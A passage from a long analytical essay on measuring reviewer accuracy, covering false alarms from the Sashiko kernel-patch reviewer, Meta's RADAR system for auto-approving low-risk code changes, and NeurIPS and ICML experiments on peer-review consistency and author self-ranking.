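Without such a set, a rising catch rate is ambiguous, because a reviewer can find more bugs by commenting more. Suppose a reviewer catches 32% of bugs and comments on 10% of clean patches, and its scores for faulty and clean patches follow bell curves of equal width. It could lower its threshold until it comments on 23% of clean patches, and it would then catch 53% of bugs without getting better at telling faulty patches from clean ones. Gushchin attributes Sashiko's improvement to better models and instructions, which is plausible, but the replay alone can't rule out a lower threshold.

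Jin and Chen's 2026 benchmark of code judges avoids this problem by pairing each faulty program with a correct one. GPT-4o rejected correct programs much more often when asked for an explanation and a fix. A test with only faulty programs would have hidden that increase and favoured the prompt that caused it.

GitHub's ReviewBench instead addresses the problem of unknown bugs by using a pooled list of correct findings. Its catch rates aren't comparable with Sashiko's, because Sashiko was tested only on bugs that human reviewers had missed. A complete list of correct findings can help identify wrong comments, but measuring how often a reviewer stays silent when it should also requires code changes with nothing to find.

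A clean set of kernel patches would be hard to assemble, because a patch without a later fix may contain a bug that nobody has noticed. Patches that have been in heavy use for years are safer choices, but they should match the faulty ones in size and subsystem. Another option is to combine each faulty patch with its later fix and test whether Sashiko still reports the bug. The two versions would differ only in the repair, although other bugs might remain in both.

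### Disagreement over the false-alarm rate

Estimates of Sashiko's false-alarm rate vary widely. The documentation puts it "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and places most of the false alarms in a grey area. Krzysztof Kozlowski, who objected to the tags, estimated that 80–90% of findings were false. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80–90% of those he had seen were true. Both estimates were rough impressions from different patches, and Gushchin notes that the instructions cover some subsystems better than others.

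The disagreement is partly about what to count. Andrew Morton, who maintains memory management, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes, one of his sub-maintainers, pointed out that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, not the share of comments that were correct. The Microsoft employee's analysis includes 466 findings from 204 reviews, or 2.3 per review. If 60% of those reviews had one correct finding and the rest had none, only 26% of the findings would be correct.

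Some comments are also correct but irrelevant to the decision. About 9% of the findings concerned older bugs in the surrounding code, and these were concentrated in 19% of the reviews. Such bugs may be worth fixing, but they are no reason to reject the new patch. In other cases Sashiko misses the context. *mm/virtio: skip redundant zeroing of host-zeroed pages* (2026) is a series of 37 patches, and its developer complained that Sashiko reported a missing optimisation that later patches in the series added.

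The false-alarm rate became more important when Morton proposed that patch authors should have to respond to Sashiko's feedback. Stoakes and other sub-maintainers objected, and Alden (2026) covers the dispute in *The role of LLMs in patch review*, an article on the kernel news site LWN. Reading a false alarm already takes an author some time. If authors must answer every comment, they also have to write a reply, which the maintainer then has to read.

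### Whether false alarms add bugs

In April 2026, LWN readers debated a more serious problem with false alarms. After Paf (2026) praised the replay test in *False positive identification rate*, another reader, iabervon, replied that it measures only half of the effect. A convincing false alarm may lead a developer to change correct code and break it, though people tend to assume that developers fix the real bugs and ignore the false alarms. If Sashiko caught half the bugs but its other comments led developers to add twice as many, the code would get worse.

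Paf thought this was fair in principle but exaggerated. In Paf's experience, Sashiko was rarely wrong when it firmly called something a bug, and its weaker comments were tentative and often pointed to code that was hard to read. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, gave some support to both sides. Sashiko had correctly identified a mistake, but its confusing solutions misled him for a while. He also learned from working out why a false alarm was wrong, though he understood that someone short of time might see it differently.

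In the example with 1,000 patches, Sashiko finds 100 bugs. For iabervon's worry to come true, developers responding to its false alarms would have to introduce 100 new ones. That would take a new bug for one in three false alarms if Sashiko raises them on 300 patches, or one in six if it raises them on 600. Such rates seem unlikely for experienced developers, but even one in twenty would add 30 bugs with 600 false alarms. Researchers could measure the effect by checking how often changes made in response to Sashiko's comments later needed fixes.

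False alarms can also make people stop reading. An LWN reader, replying to mb (2026), *Everyone insane or what?*, summarised an article by the developers of Coverity, an older commercial bug finder. The developers regarded more than 30% false reports as definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. If they had to choose, they preferred fewer false alarms to more bugs found. The first few reports mattered most, because users who saw bad ones rejected the tool. Kozlowski had stopped reading Sashiko's reviews by May. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a more extreme case, in which the software project curl closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

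Coverity's limits apply to the share of reports that are false, which depends on the fault rate as well as the tool. If Sashiko finds 100 bugs in 1,000 patches and makes one comment per problem, it can raise at most 42 false alarms without exceeding the 30% limit. If only 5% of the patches are faulty, it finds 25 bugs and can raise at most 10 false alarms. Users may therefore lose patience with a tool because their code has fewer faults.

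Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another maintainer, does not accept such a limit. He wrote in the May thread that even 20–30% accuracy would be worthwhile if the tool was good at finding exploitable security flaws. This makes sense because a missed security flaw can do far more harm than a wasted check. He also wanted much shorter reports, after Sashiko sent nine replies to a series of 13 patches.

### Eighty agents and one test

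Having several models check each patch can reduce false alarms. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the kernel developer Jakub Kicinski and his colleagues do this to filter out invented findings. The method works well only against errors that the models don't share.

Agarwal used more than 80 AI agents to search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents endorsed a finding that it contained a flaw called a Bleichenbacher padding oracle. An attacker exploits such a flaw by sending many altered copies of an encrypted message. If the software reacts differently when the decrypted data happens to have the correct format, or padding, the attacker can gradually recover the message. All ten agents assigned to this finding confirmed it, including a senior agent that acted as arbiter.

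Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing from them. All the earlier agents had assumed that correct padding meant the software had recovered the real key. That is true for the original message, but an altered message with correct padding produces a wrong key, and the software's next check fails just as it does when the padding is incorrect.

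If each of the ten agents had independently had a 20% chance of endorsing a false finding, all ten would have endorsed it about once in ten million cases. But the agents shared a mistaken assumption, so their ten endorsements provided little more evidence than one. Agarwal concludes that unanimity by itself should not raise confidence.

Agents can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In lcms2, a colour-management library, they dismissed one because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 MB. An agent with different instructions found a way to trigger it with 4.8 KB, and the flaw later received an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. These are a few cases from one person's project, so they don't show how often unanimous agents are wrong.

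Agarwal now requires an empirical test before reporting a security flaw, but a test can be faulty too. In wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test appeared to confirm a leak of secret data, but it had detected a value that it had computed itself.

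## Meta's system that approves code changes without a human reviewer

Sashiko sends its findings to people, and a maintainer decides whether to merge the patch. Meta has automated this decision for part of its code with a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, where a "diff" is a proposed change). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) says Meta built the system because it was short of reviewers. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI coding agents, and the changes people submitted more than doubled in length. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

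RADAR either approves a change or passes it to a human reviewer. A false rejection only leads to the human review that the change would have needed anyway, while a false approval can cause an outage, so it makes sense for RADAR to reject many sound changes.

### How a change gets approved

RADAR first sorts changes by whether they come from a person, a codemod or a runbook. A codemod is a program that edits code in bulk, for example to move every caller of an old function to a new one. Some codemods follow fixed rules, and others have a language model write each edit. A runbook is a prepared prompt for RACER, Meta's AI agent for routine tasks such as removing dead code.

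| Written by | Risk-score threshold | LLM review | Approval also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | No | Prior approval of the codemod |
| Codemod with a language model | 20th percentile | Yes | Prior review of its configuration |
| RACER runbook | 20th or 50th percentile | Yes | The runbook's record over 60 days |
| Person | 5th percentile by default | Yes | The author's role and experience |

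Fixed rules then exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, and anything that needs additional reviews. Human authors must have a suitable role or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and their team must have someone on call. Their changes must be finished and must not touch certain protected files.

The system then checks the change's Diff Risk Score, a model's prediction of how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious fault that affects users. A threshold at the 5th percentile lets through only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores. The threshold is the 50th percentile for runbooks with a strong safety record and the 20th for other AI sources. Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has loosened its threshold for automated sources so far that approval of their changes depends mainly on the next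 step.

In that step, an LLM reviewer reads the code and looks for types of edits that Meta considers safe, such as added tests or formatting, and for risk signals, such as bugs, security holes or large structural changes. It approves only if every edit is of a safe type, it finds no risk signal, and it rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with such a rating turn out to be sound. In the experiment with restaurant recommendations, one model's stated confidence was almost the same whether its verdict was right or wrong.

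Finally, the change must pass automated checks that don't involve a language model. Approved changes from automated sources then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. Human authors can merge a change that has passed and get a human review afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives that review.

### What the risk score contributes

Meta developed the score for code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when it used to block most changes to avoid outages. Experts had listed sensitive files for these freezes. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) calculated that blocking changes to these files would have stopped 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of the changes that caused incidents. A statistical model that blocked the same number would have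 caught 60.8%.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Abreu, Murali and colleagues improved on such models with a language model trained on past changes. The model reads a change's title, test plan and code, and its score is the probability it assigns to the answer that the change will cause an incident. They tested it on 181,052 later changes, about 0.17% of which had caused incidents. By 2025, Meta was using the score for 19 purposes, according to its report *The state of the research* (2025).

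Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 200 of 100,000 changes would cause an incident, the score flags 10,000 changes, 120 of them harmful. The other 90,000 include 80 harmful ones, so their incident rate is 0.089%, or 44% of the average. An approved change is therefore less than half as likely to cause an incident as the average change, even though the score approves 90% of changes. The typical judge of feedback on student programs approved a similar share, 94%, but 6.0% of the comments it approved were invalid, compared with 7.5% of all comments.

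The flagged changes are six times as risky as the average change, but 98.8% of them are harmless. Sending them to a human reviewer may be worthwhile, but blocking them permanently would waste a lot of work.

The results that Meta has published for real changes are less impressive than the illustration at the same approval rate:

| Model | Changes approved | Harmful changes caught | Risk of an approved change, relative to average |
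|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration in Adams and colleagues | 90% | 60% | 44% |
| Language model in Abreu and colleagues | 95% | 26.2% | 78% |
| Same | 90% | 42.3% | 64% |
| Same | 50% | 88.5% | 23% |
| Statistical model in Mockus and colleagues | 72.7% | 60.8% | 54% |

The score that RADAR uses may be better than these older versions. But even with a good score, a percentile threshold passes a fixed share of changes, whatever their quality. Suppose that more AI-written code doubled the incident rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, and that Meta recalculated the percentiles on the new changes. A threshold at the 50th percentile would still pass half of them. If the score ranked them as well as before, the incident rate among those that passed would also double, from 0.046% to 0.092%, but the approval rate would not change.

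### Approval based on the source

RADAR uses fixed rules to approve changes from vetted codemods, without having a model review each change. It approves sound and faulty changes from such a codemod alike, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the approval carries no information about the individual change. It shows only that someone has vetted the codemod.

This can still be a sensible policy. If a program makes the same edit in 5,000 places, one careful review of the program may catch more errors than 5,000 hurried reviews of its output. The risk is that if the program mishandles an unusual pattern, every change with that pattern is faulty, and RADAR approves them all.

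These changes also make the overall approval rate harder to interpret. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but not how many eligible changes came from such codemods. If the figure includes them and they made up a fifth of eligible changes, RADAR approved about 50% of the rest.

A runbook is eligible only if, in the past 60 days, its changes caused no production incidents, people reverted or rejected few of them, and enough landed (merged into the shared code) to support a judgment. If two runbooks made identical edits, RADAR would block the one with a history of reverts. RADAR also limits how many changes a runbook can land per day, with a maximum of 2,000 for those with the best records.

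A runbook's clean record is stronger evidence when it covers more changes, but the paper doesn't give the minimum number. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two changes in a thousand cause outages at Meta. A runbook with this average risk would have an 82% chance of making 100 changes without an incident, and a 14% chance of making 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a runbook is safer than average takes about 1,500 changes without an incident. Reverts and rejections are probably more common than incidents, so they can expose a bad runbook sooner. But once RADAR approves most of a runbook's changes, few people read them, so a low rejection rate becomes weaker evidence that the runbook is safe.

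For changes written by people, RADAR relies on the author's standing. PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine-learning project, calls the system "predicated on trust of the author". The project therefore planned to limit its own version to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files involved. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that this version now approves maintainers' changes. Even if the reviewer's error rates were the same for strangers, an approved change from a stranger would be less likely to be sound, because a smaller share of strangers' changes would be sound before review.

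### What the outcomes show

By the time the paper appeared in May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but RADAR receives safer changes. It excludes sensitive code, favours routine tasks and selects changes with low risk scores, so its changes would probably have caused fewer incidents even if the LLM reviewer had approved them at random.

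The approval rate is a sign of this selection. With the threshold at the 50th percentile, half of all changes pass the risk score, and the remaining checks can only lower that share. Yet RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, so either eligible changes have lower risk scores than Meta's changes in general, or many of them bypass the score.

The results in Abreu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the score alone could explain. The half of changes with the lowest scores had 23% of the average incident rate. If RADAR's changes were typical of that half, they would cause between a quarter and an eighth as many incidents per change as all other changes, depending on how much of the half RADAR handled. The reported difference is a factor of 50, so a factor of roughly 6 to 12 would remain unexplained. The LLM reviewer may account for part of it, but so may the fixed rules, the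 source records and the simplicity of tasks such as removing dead code.

Selection may also explain why incidents fell so much more than reverts. A mistake in an internal tool may lead to a revert without ever affecting users. If RADAR mainly selects changes that do little harm when they are wrong, its incident rate will look much better than its fault rate. People may also notice fewer mistakes in code that nobody reviewed, which would keep the number of reverts down.

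The paper's denominator also makes the ratios harder to interpret. It gives both rates per reviewed change, including about 204,000 changes that RADAR did not land. If all the incidents and reverts came from changes RADAR landed, the rates per landed change would be 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would then be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate would be just over half of the rate for other changes. If people reviewed and landed many of the remaining changes, the ratios partly reflect human review.

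Adams and colleagues don't give absolute rates either. If 0.2% of other changes caused incidents, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 21 incidents among the 535,290 changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Prime Video, found that about 5% of changes there led to incidents, though companies may define incidents differently. One fiftieth of that rate would mean about 535 incidents.

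Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Hindsight tends to make faults look obvious, so this conclusion is some reason to think that skipping human review did little harm. The paper mentions it only in a footnote and doesn't explain how the experts decided.

### The relaxed threshold

Meta had relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile before it measured the 60.31% approval rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that the change increased approvals without making the system less safe. But they give no approval rate from before the change, and their figures for reverts and incidents cover the whole period. They also acknowledge that Meta may have changed other things at the same time, such as the sources it admitted or the behaviour of its models.

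Risk could increase considerably without showing in the pooled figures. The safest half of changes in Abreu and colleagues' test contained 11.5% of the incidents. If the safest quarter contained 3%, relaxing the threshold from the safest quarter to the safest half would double the number of changes that pass and nearly quadruple the incidents among them. The incident rate among passing changes would rise from 12% to 23% of the average. This could still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm an incident does compared with the human reviews saved, since 23% of a rate of two in a thousand is less than one in two thousand.

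Anthropic's Claude Code team has published a similar before-and-after comparison. Anthropic's commercial review tool leaves approval to people, but this team uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Better review could explain the fall, but so could a larger share of easy changes. If a team that reverts 20 of 1,000 changes adds 1,000 trivial changes and reverts three of them, its revert rate falls from 2% to 1.15%, a drop of more than 40%, even though its review has not improved.

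### Separating selection from review

Comparing changes of similar risk removes part of the selection effect. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company Vercel reports such a comparison. A language model there labels each change as high or low risk and approves the low-risk ones, though engineers could still ask for a human review. None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review needed reverting, compared with two of the 513 (0.39%) that had one.

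Vercel's usual revert rate was 1.7%, so low-risk changes had less than a quarter of the usual rate even when people reviewed them. Selection alone can therefore produce a difference as large as the one in Meta's revert rates, though two reverts are too few to estimate the difference precisely or to show whether skipping review has an effect. If it had no effect, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group 19% of the time. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have picked the harder ones.

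Meta could solve this problem by sending a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers before landing them, and landing the rest as usual. Both groups would contain about the same mix of authors, tasks and risk scores, so any difference in later reverts or incidents beyond chance would be due to the human review.

Incidents are too rare to be a practical measure. If approved changes cause incidents at a rate of 0.004%, a fiftieth of two in a thousand, an experiment would need more than a million changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that human review halves the rate. Reverts are more practical. If the revert rate were a third of Vercel's usual 1.7%, about 8,000 changes in each group would be enough. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so it could approve that many in little more than a day.

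This experiment would measure what human review adds to RADAR, but not how well RADAR tells sound changes from faulty ones. Measuring that also requires people to check a random sample of the changes RADAR rejects, without knowing its verdicts. For example, if RADAR approves 600 of 1,000 eligible changes, and 2% of the approved changes and 6% of the rejected ones prove faulty, then 12 approved changes and 24 rejected ones are faulty. RADAR rejects 67% of the faulty changes (its catch rate) and approves 61% of the sound ones (its true approval rate), so the likelihood ratio of an approval is 1.8. If 2% of both samples were faulty, the ratio would be 1, and RADAR's good record would be due entirely to which changes were eligible.

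The people checking the samples will miss some faults, but the likelihood ratio hardly changes if they miss the same proportion in both samples. To measure the LLM reviewer alone, Meta could restrict both samples to changes that had already passed the fixed rules and the risk score.

In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly assigned 15,794 of Meta's riskiest code changes either to normal review or to a process that added an expert reviewer and a warning before landing. In the second group, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, while the time from submission to landing rose by only 0.45%. The study did not report whether the extra review prevented incidents. Lower risk scores are weaker evidence than fewer incidents would be, because authors may revise a change in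 ways that reduce its score more than its actual risk.

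## What acceptance means in human peer review

When RADAR does not approve a change, Meta relies on a human reviewer, and most tests of AI reviewers use human verdicts as the standard. But human reviewers disagree with one another. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, measured this disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees independently review the same papers.

### Two committees for the same papers

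In both years, the organisers picked about 10% of submissions at random and gave each of these papers two separate sets of reviewers. Each set worked under its own area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. The reviewers did not know which papers had a second committee. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyse the 2014 experiment, which they ran as program chairs. The 2021 chairs report theirs in Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

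If both committees accepted a share a of the papers at random, they would disagree on 2a(1 − a) of them, and each would reject a share 1 − a of the papers that the other accepted. The table compares the results with these values.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers each committee accepted | 43 and 44 (26.2%) | 206 and 195 (22.7%) |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
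| Same, with random selection | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Same, with random selection | 73.8% | 77.3% |

About half of the papers NeurIPS accepted would have been rejected if a different committee had reviewed them. The 2014 experiment used a small sample, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share could have been between about 38% and 62%. The larger 2021 experiment gave nearly the same result, although the conference had grown more than fivefold.

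The 2021 disagreement rate is lower partly because it includes 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which count as agreement. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and gets 26.6%. Huang also finds no clear trend in a similar estimate for the conference ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Other features of the experiment may have increased the disagreement. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. Many of the disagreements were mild, and the 2021 rate falls to 16.0% if a borderline decision by one area chair counts as agreement with a neighbouring decision by the other.

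In the 2021 experiment, a paper had a 22.7% chance of acceptance by a given committee. That chance was 49.4% if the other committee accepted the paper and 14.9% if the other rejected it. At a 22.7% acceptance rate, a verdict can carry up to 0.77 bits of information, but one committee's verdict removed only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other's.

### Why selectivity does not bring accuracy

The 2021 area chairs marked some decisions as open to change, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could estimate the outcomes if the conference had accepted fewer or more papers. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

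| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected by the other committee | With random selection | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for a talk or spotlight | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 0.08 |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 0.25 |
| All actual acceptances | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 0.35 |
| Also borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 0.35 |

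The strictest standard, selection for a talk or spotlight, was the most arbitrary. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees still agreed on more than 94% of all papers, because both left out nearly all of them. An author who knew only that the conference highlights 3% of submissions might wrongly think the distinction is very reliable.

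Little of the list of talks would repeat, partly because chairs choose talks for reasons other than the scores, such as broad interest. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, note that about a quarter of the 2021 list would have repeated if the conference had taken the papers with the highest average scores, compared with about a tenth under the chairs' choices.

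Arbuzov and colleagues also built a simulation that reproduces the results of both experiments, and used it to estimate how often papers of different quality are accepted. With three reviews per paper and an acceptance rate of 24.5%, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% is accepted 74% of the time, one between the top 10% and the top 25% is accepted 51% of the time, and one from the bottom half is accepted 5% of the time. Papers from the bottom half still make up about one in ten accepted papers, because there are so many of them.

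If the conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, 63% of the accepted papers belong to the best quarter. The true approval rate is also 63%, the catch rate is about 88%, and the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is 5.1. The verdicts are much better than chance, but they remove only about a fifth of the uncertainty about whether a paper belongs to the best quarter. Increasing the reviews per paper from three to eight raises the 74% figure only to 90% and takes nearly three times as much of reviewers' time.

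"Quality" in this simulation means whatever all reviewers' judgments have in common, which may not be the paper's real merit. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. As an outside check, they compared reviewers' scores with citation counts seven years later. Among the 414 papers presented in 2014, the correlation was not significant (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was weak but clear (0.22), and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Citations also measure popularity, not just merit.

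### Strict and lenient reviewers

Reviewers disagree partly because they use the scoring scale differently. Peer review researchers call this miscalibration, although it concerns scores, not stated probabilities.

Suppose paper A deserves a 7 and paper B a 5, and a conference accepts papers that score at least 6. A strict reviewer gives every paper two points less than it deserves, and a lenient one gives every paper one point more. If the strict reviewer gets A and the lenient one gets B, A scores 5 and B scores 6, so the conference rejects the better paper and accepts the worse one. If they swap papers, A scores 8 and B scores 3, and both decisions are right.

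Both reviewers would have put A above B if they had read both papers. Each has perfect ordering but poor placement. When the conference merges their scores into one list, the difference in placement becomes an error in ordering, and changing the threshold can't fix it. A threshold of 5 would let in both papers, and a threshold above 6 would keep both out.

### Estimating each reviewer's offset

The most common remedy is a statistical model that splits each score into three parts:

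score = quality of the paper + offset of the reviewer + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

In the example, the offsets are −2 and +1, and subtracting them restores the scores of 7 and 5. In practice, organisers have to estimate the offsets by comparing each reviewer's scores with other reviewers' scores for the same papers. The usual version of this method assumes that a reviewer's offset is the same for every paper and that all three parts follow bell curves. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes its use by the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funds research.

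Cortes and Lawrence fitted such a model to about 6,000 scores from 2014, on a scale from 1 to 10. The variance was 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for individual opinion. Offsets therefore caused less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and most of the disagreement between reviewers came from their individual opinions of the papers. Removing the offsets would raise the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper only from 0.46 to 0.50.

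Estimating the offsets is also difficult, because most reviewers had only four papers. Suppose a reviewer's four scores are on average one point too low, and the organisers somehow know exactly what each paper deserves. The reviewer may be strict, or may just have disliked these four papers. Given the variances above, the best estimate of the offset is

0.24 / (0.24 + 1.27/4) = 0.43 points

so the organisers should correct for less than half of the apparent strictness. With 80 items per reviewer, the number *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* uses to imitate the Swiss process, the same calculation gives 0.94 points. A correction that works well for a grant panel can thus add errors at a conference, especially if the organisers subtract each reviewer's average without allowing for chance. John Langford, program chair of the conference ICML in 2012, tried normalising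 reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful", according to Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*.

The model also requires reviewers to have papers in common. Specialists in different fields rarely review the same papers, so the data can't show whether one field has stricter reviewers or weaker papers. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers and found that papers with the same average score were accepted at different rates in different topics. In 2026, at a score of about 5, the acceptance rate was 15 percentage points higher for topics at the 90th percentile than for topics at the 10th. Area chairs may have been correcting for strict reviewers in some fields, or they may have applied different standards themselves. Xu and colleagues recommend that conferences publish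 acceptance rates by topic and score and state any field-specific criteria, so that outsiders can check.

### Rankings in place of scores

A conference can avoid the problem of scales by using only each reviewer's ranking of the papers. The strict and the lenient reviewer would both rank A above B. This works even if the gap between their scores varies from paper to paper, as long as each gives higher scores to better papers.

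However, a ranking doesn't show whether a reviewer's best paper is excellent or just the least bad of four. To compare papers that no single reviewer has read, organisers need chains of shared papers and a model of how quality affects rankings. Rankings also don't resolve genuine differences of opinion, which require more judgments. Arbuzov and colleagues propose combining rankings with more judgments. Twenty people each rank a short summary of the paper within a set of ten summaries, and only the finalists get full reviews. In their simulation, papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% are then accepted 95.5% of the time, up from 74%, and reviewing takes little more than half as long. This result assumes that ranking summaries this way is as accurate as a full review, which hasn't been tested.

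Wang and Shah proved that reviewers' scores can be useful beyond the rankings they imply, even if reviewers' scales differ arbitrarily. Many researchers had thought that only the rankings would be useful in that situation. In Wang and Shah's simplest case, there are two papers and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one paper, assigned at random. The scales can be anything, as long as each reviewer would give a better paper a higher score. Rankings are useless here because nobody has read both papers.

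Choosing the paper with the higher score is no better than guessing in the example with A and B. It picks A under one assignment and B under the other, so it is right half the time. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing for all possible scales. But a rule that involves chance can do so. It chooses the higher-scoring paper with probability

½ × (1 + w(d))

where d is the difference between the scores and w is any function that rises with d from zero towards 1, such as d/(1 + d). When A scores 5 and B scores 6, d is 1 and the rule picks B three times out of four, so it is right 25% of the time. When A scores 8 and B scores 3, d is 5 and the rule picks A 92% of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, it is right 58% of the time.

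The rule works because whenever one assignment puts the worse paper ahead, the other puts the better paper ahead by more, and the rule gives larger differences more weight. This happens because A's leads over B under the two assignments, here −1 and +5, add up to the strict reviewer's preference for A plus the lenient reviewer's, and both preferences are positive. The advantage over guessing can be tiny, though, and authors might object to a conference that sometimes prefers the lower-scoring paper by lot. The result is mainly a reason not to discard scores.

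### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors, who often submit several papers to the same conference, are another source of information. Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposed the isotonic mechanism, which asks an author to rank their own submissions. It then adjusts the reviewers' scores to agree with that ranking, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

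For example, suppose reviewers give an author's four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third paper is better than the second. The mechanism averages the two scores that conflict with the author's ranking, which gives 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If the scores already agree with the ranking, it leaves them unchanged.

Su proved that honest authors do best under this mechanism, and that the adjusted scores are on average at least as accurate as the originals, given three assumptions:

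- The author knows the true order of the papers.
- Reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for all of the author's papers, so that none of them can expect harsher or less reliable reviews than the others.
- The benefit to the author is the sum of the benefits from each paper, and each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the point before it.

Under the last assumption, authors prefer one very high score and one low score to two middling ones, so they have no reason to use a strong paper to raise a weak one's score. Su (2022) also proved in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* that, under these conditions, a full ranking is the most detailed information a conference can count on authors to report honestly; if asked for scores, they would exaggerate.

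The last assumption is doubtful for acceptance decisions. An author who only wants as many acceptances as possible gains a lot from the point that lifts a paper over the threshold and nothing from further points. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives an example with three papers that score 2, −1 and −1, at a conference that accepts any paper with a score of at least 0. An honest ranking gets one paper accepted. If the author ranks the best paper last, the mechanism averages all three scores to 0, and the conference accepts all three.

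### The trials at ICML

ICML tested the mechanism in 2023 without letting it affect any decisions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 submissions. For each paper, they picked one review score at random, adjusted it using the rankings, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 19% to 23%, from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

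The benefit in practice would probably be smaller, because conferences use the average of three or four scores, which is less noisy than a single score. Some of the improvement may also come from the averaging itself, which can reduce error even when the author's ranking is wrong. These authors also had no reason to rank strategically, and only 59.4% of those surveyed said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted.

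Still, the rankings contain information. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, by the conference's integrity chairs, Su and Su, reports that the papers authors ranked highest received on average twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' first choice. Authors may have promoted their favourites more, but the rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

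The mechanism also favours people with many submissions. In Su, Zhang and colleagues' *Rejoinder* (2026), the error fell by more than half for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each, but by only 15% for authors who ranked two. Authors with a single paper can't take part, though 77% of the 2023 submissions had at least one author who submitted several papers. Splitting long rankings by topic makes the benefits more equal but reduces the improvement for prolific authors.

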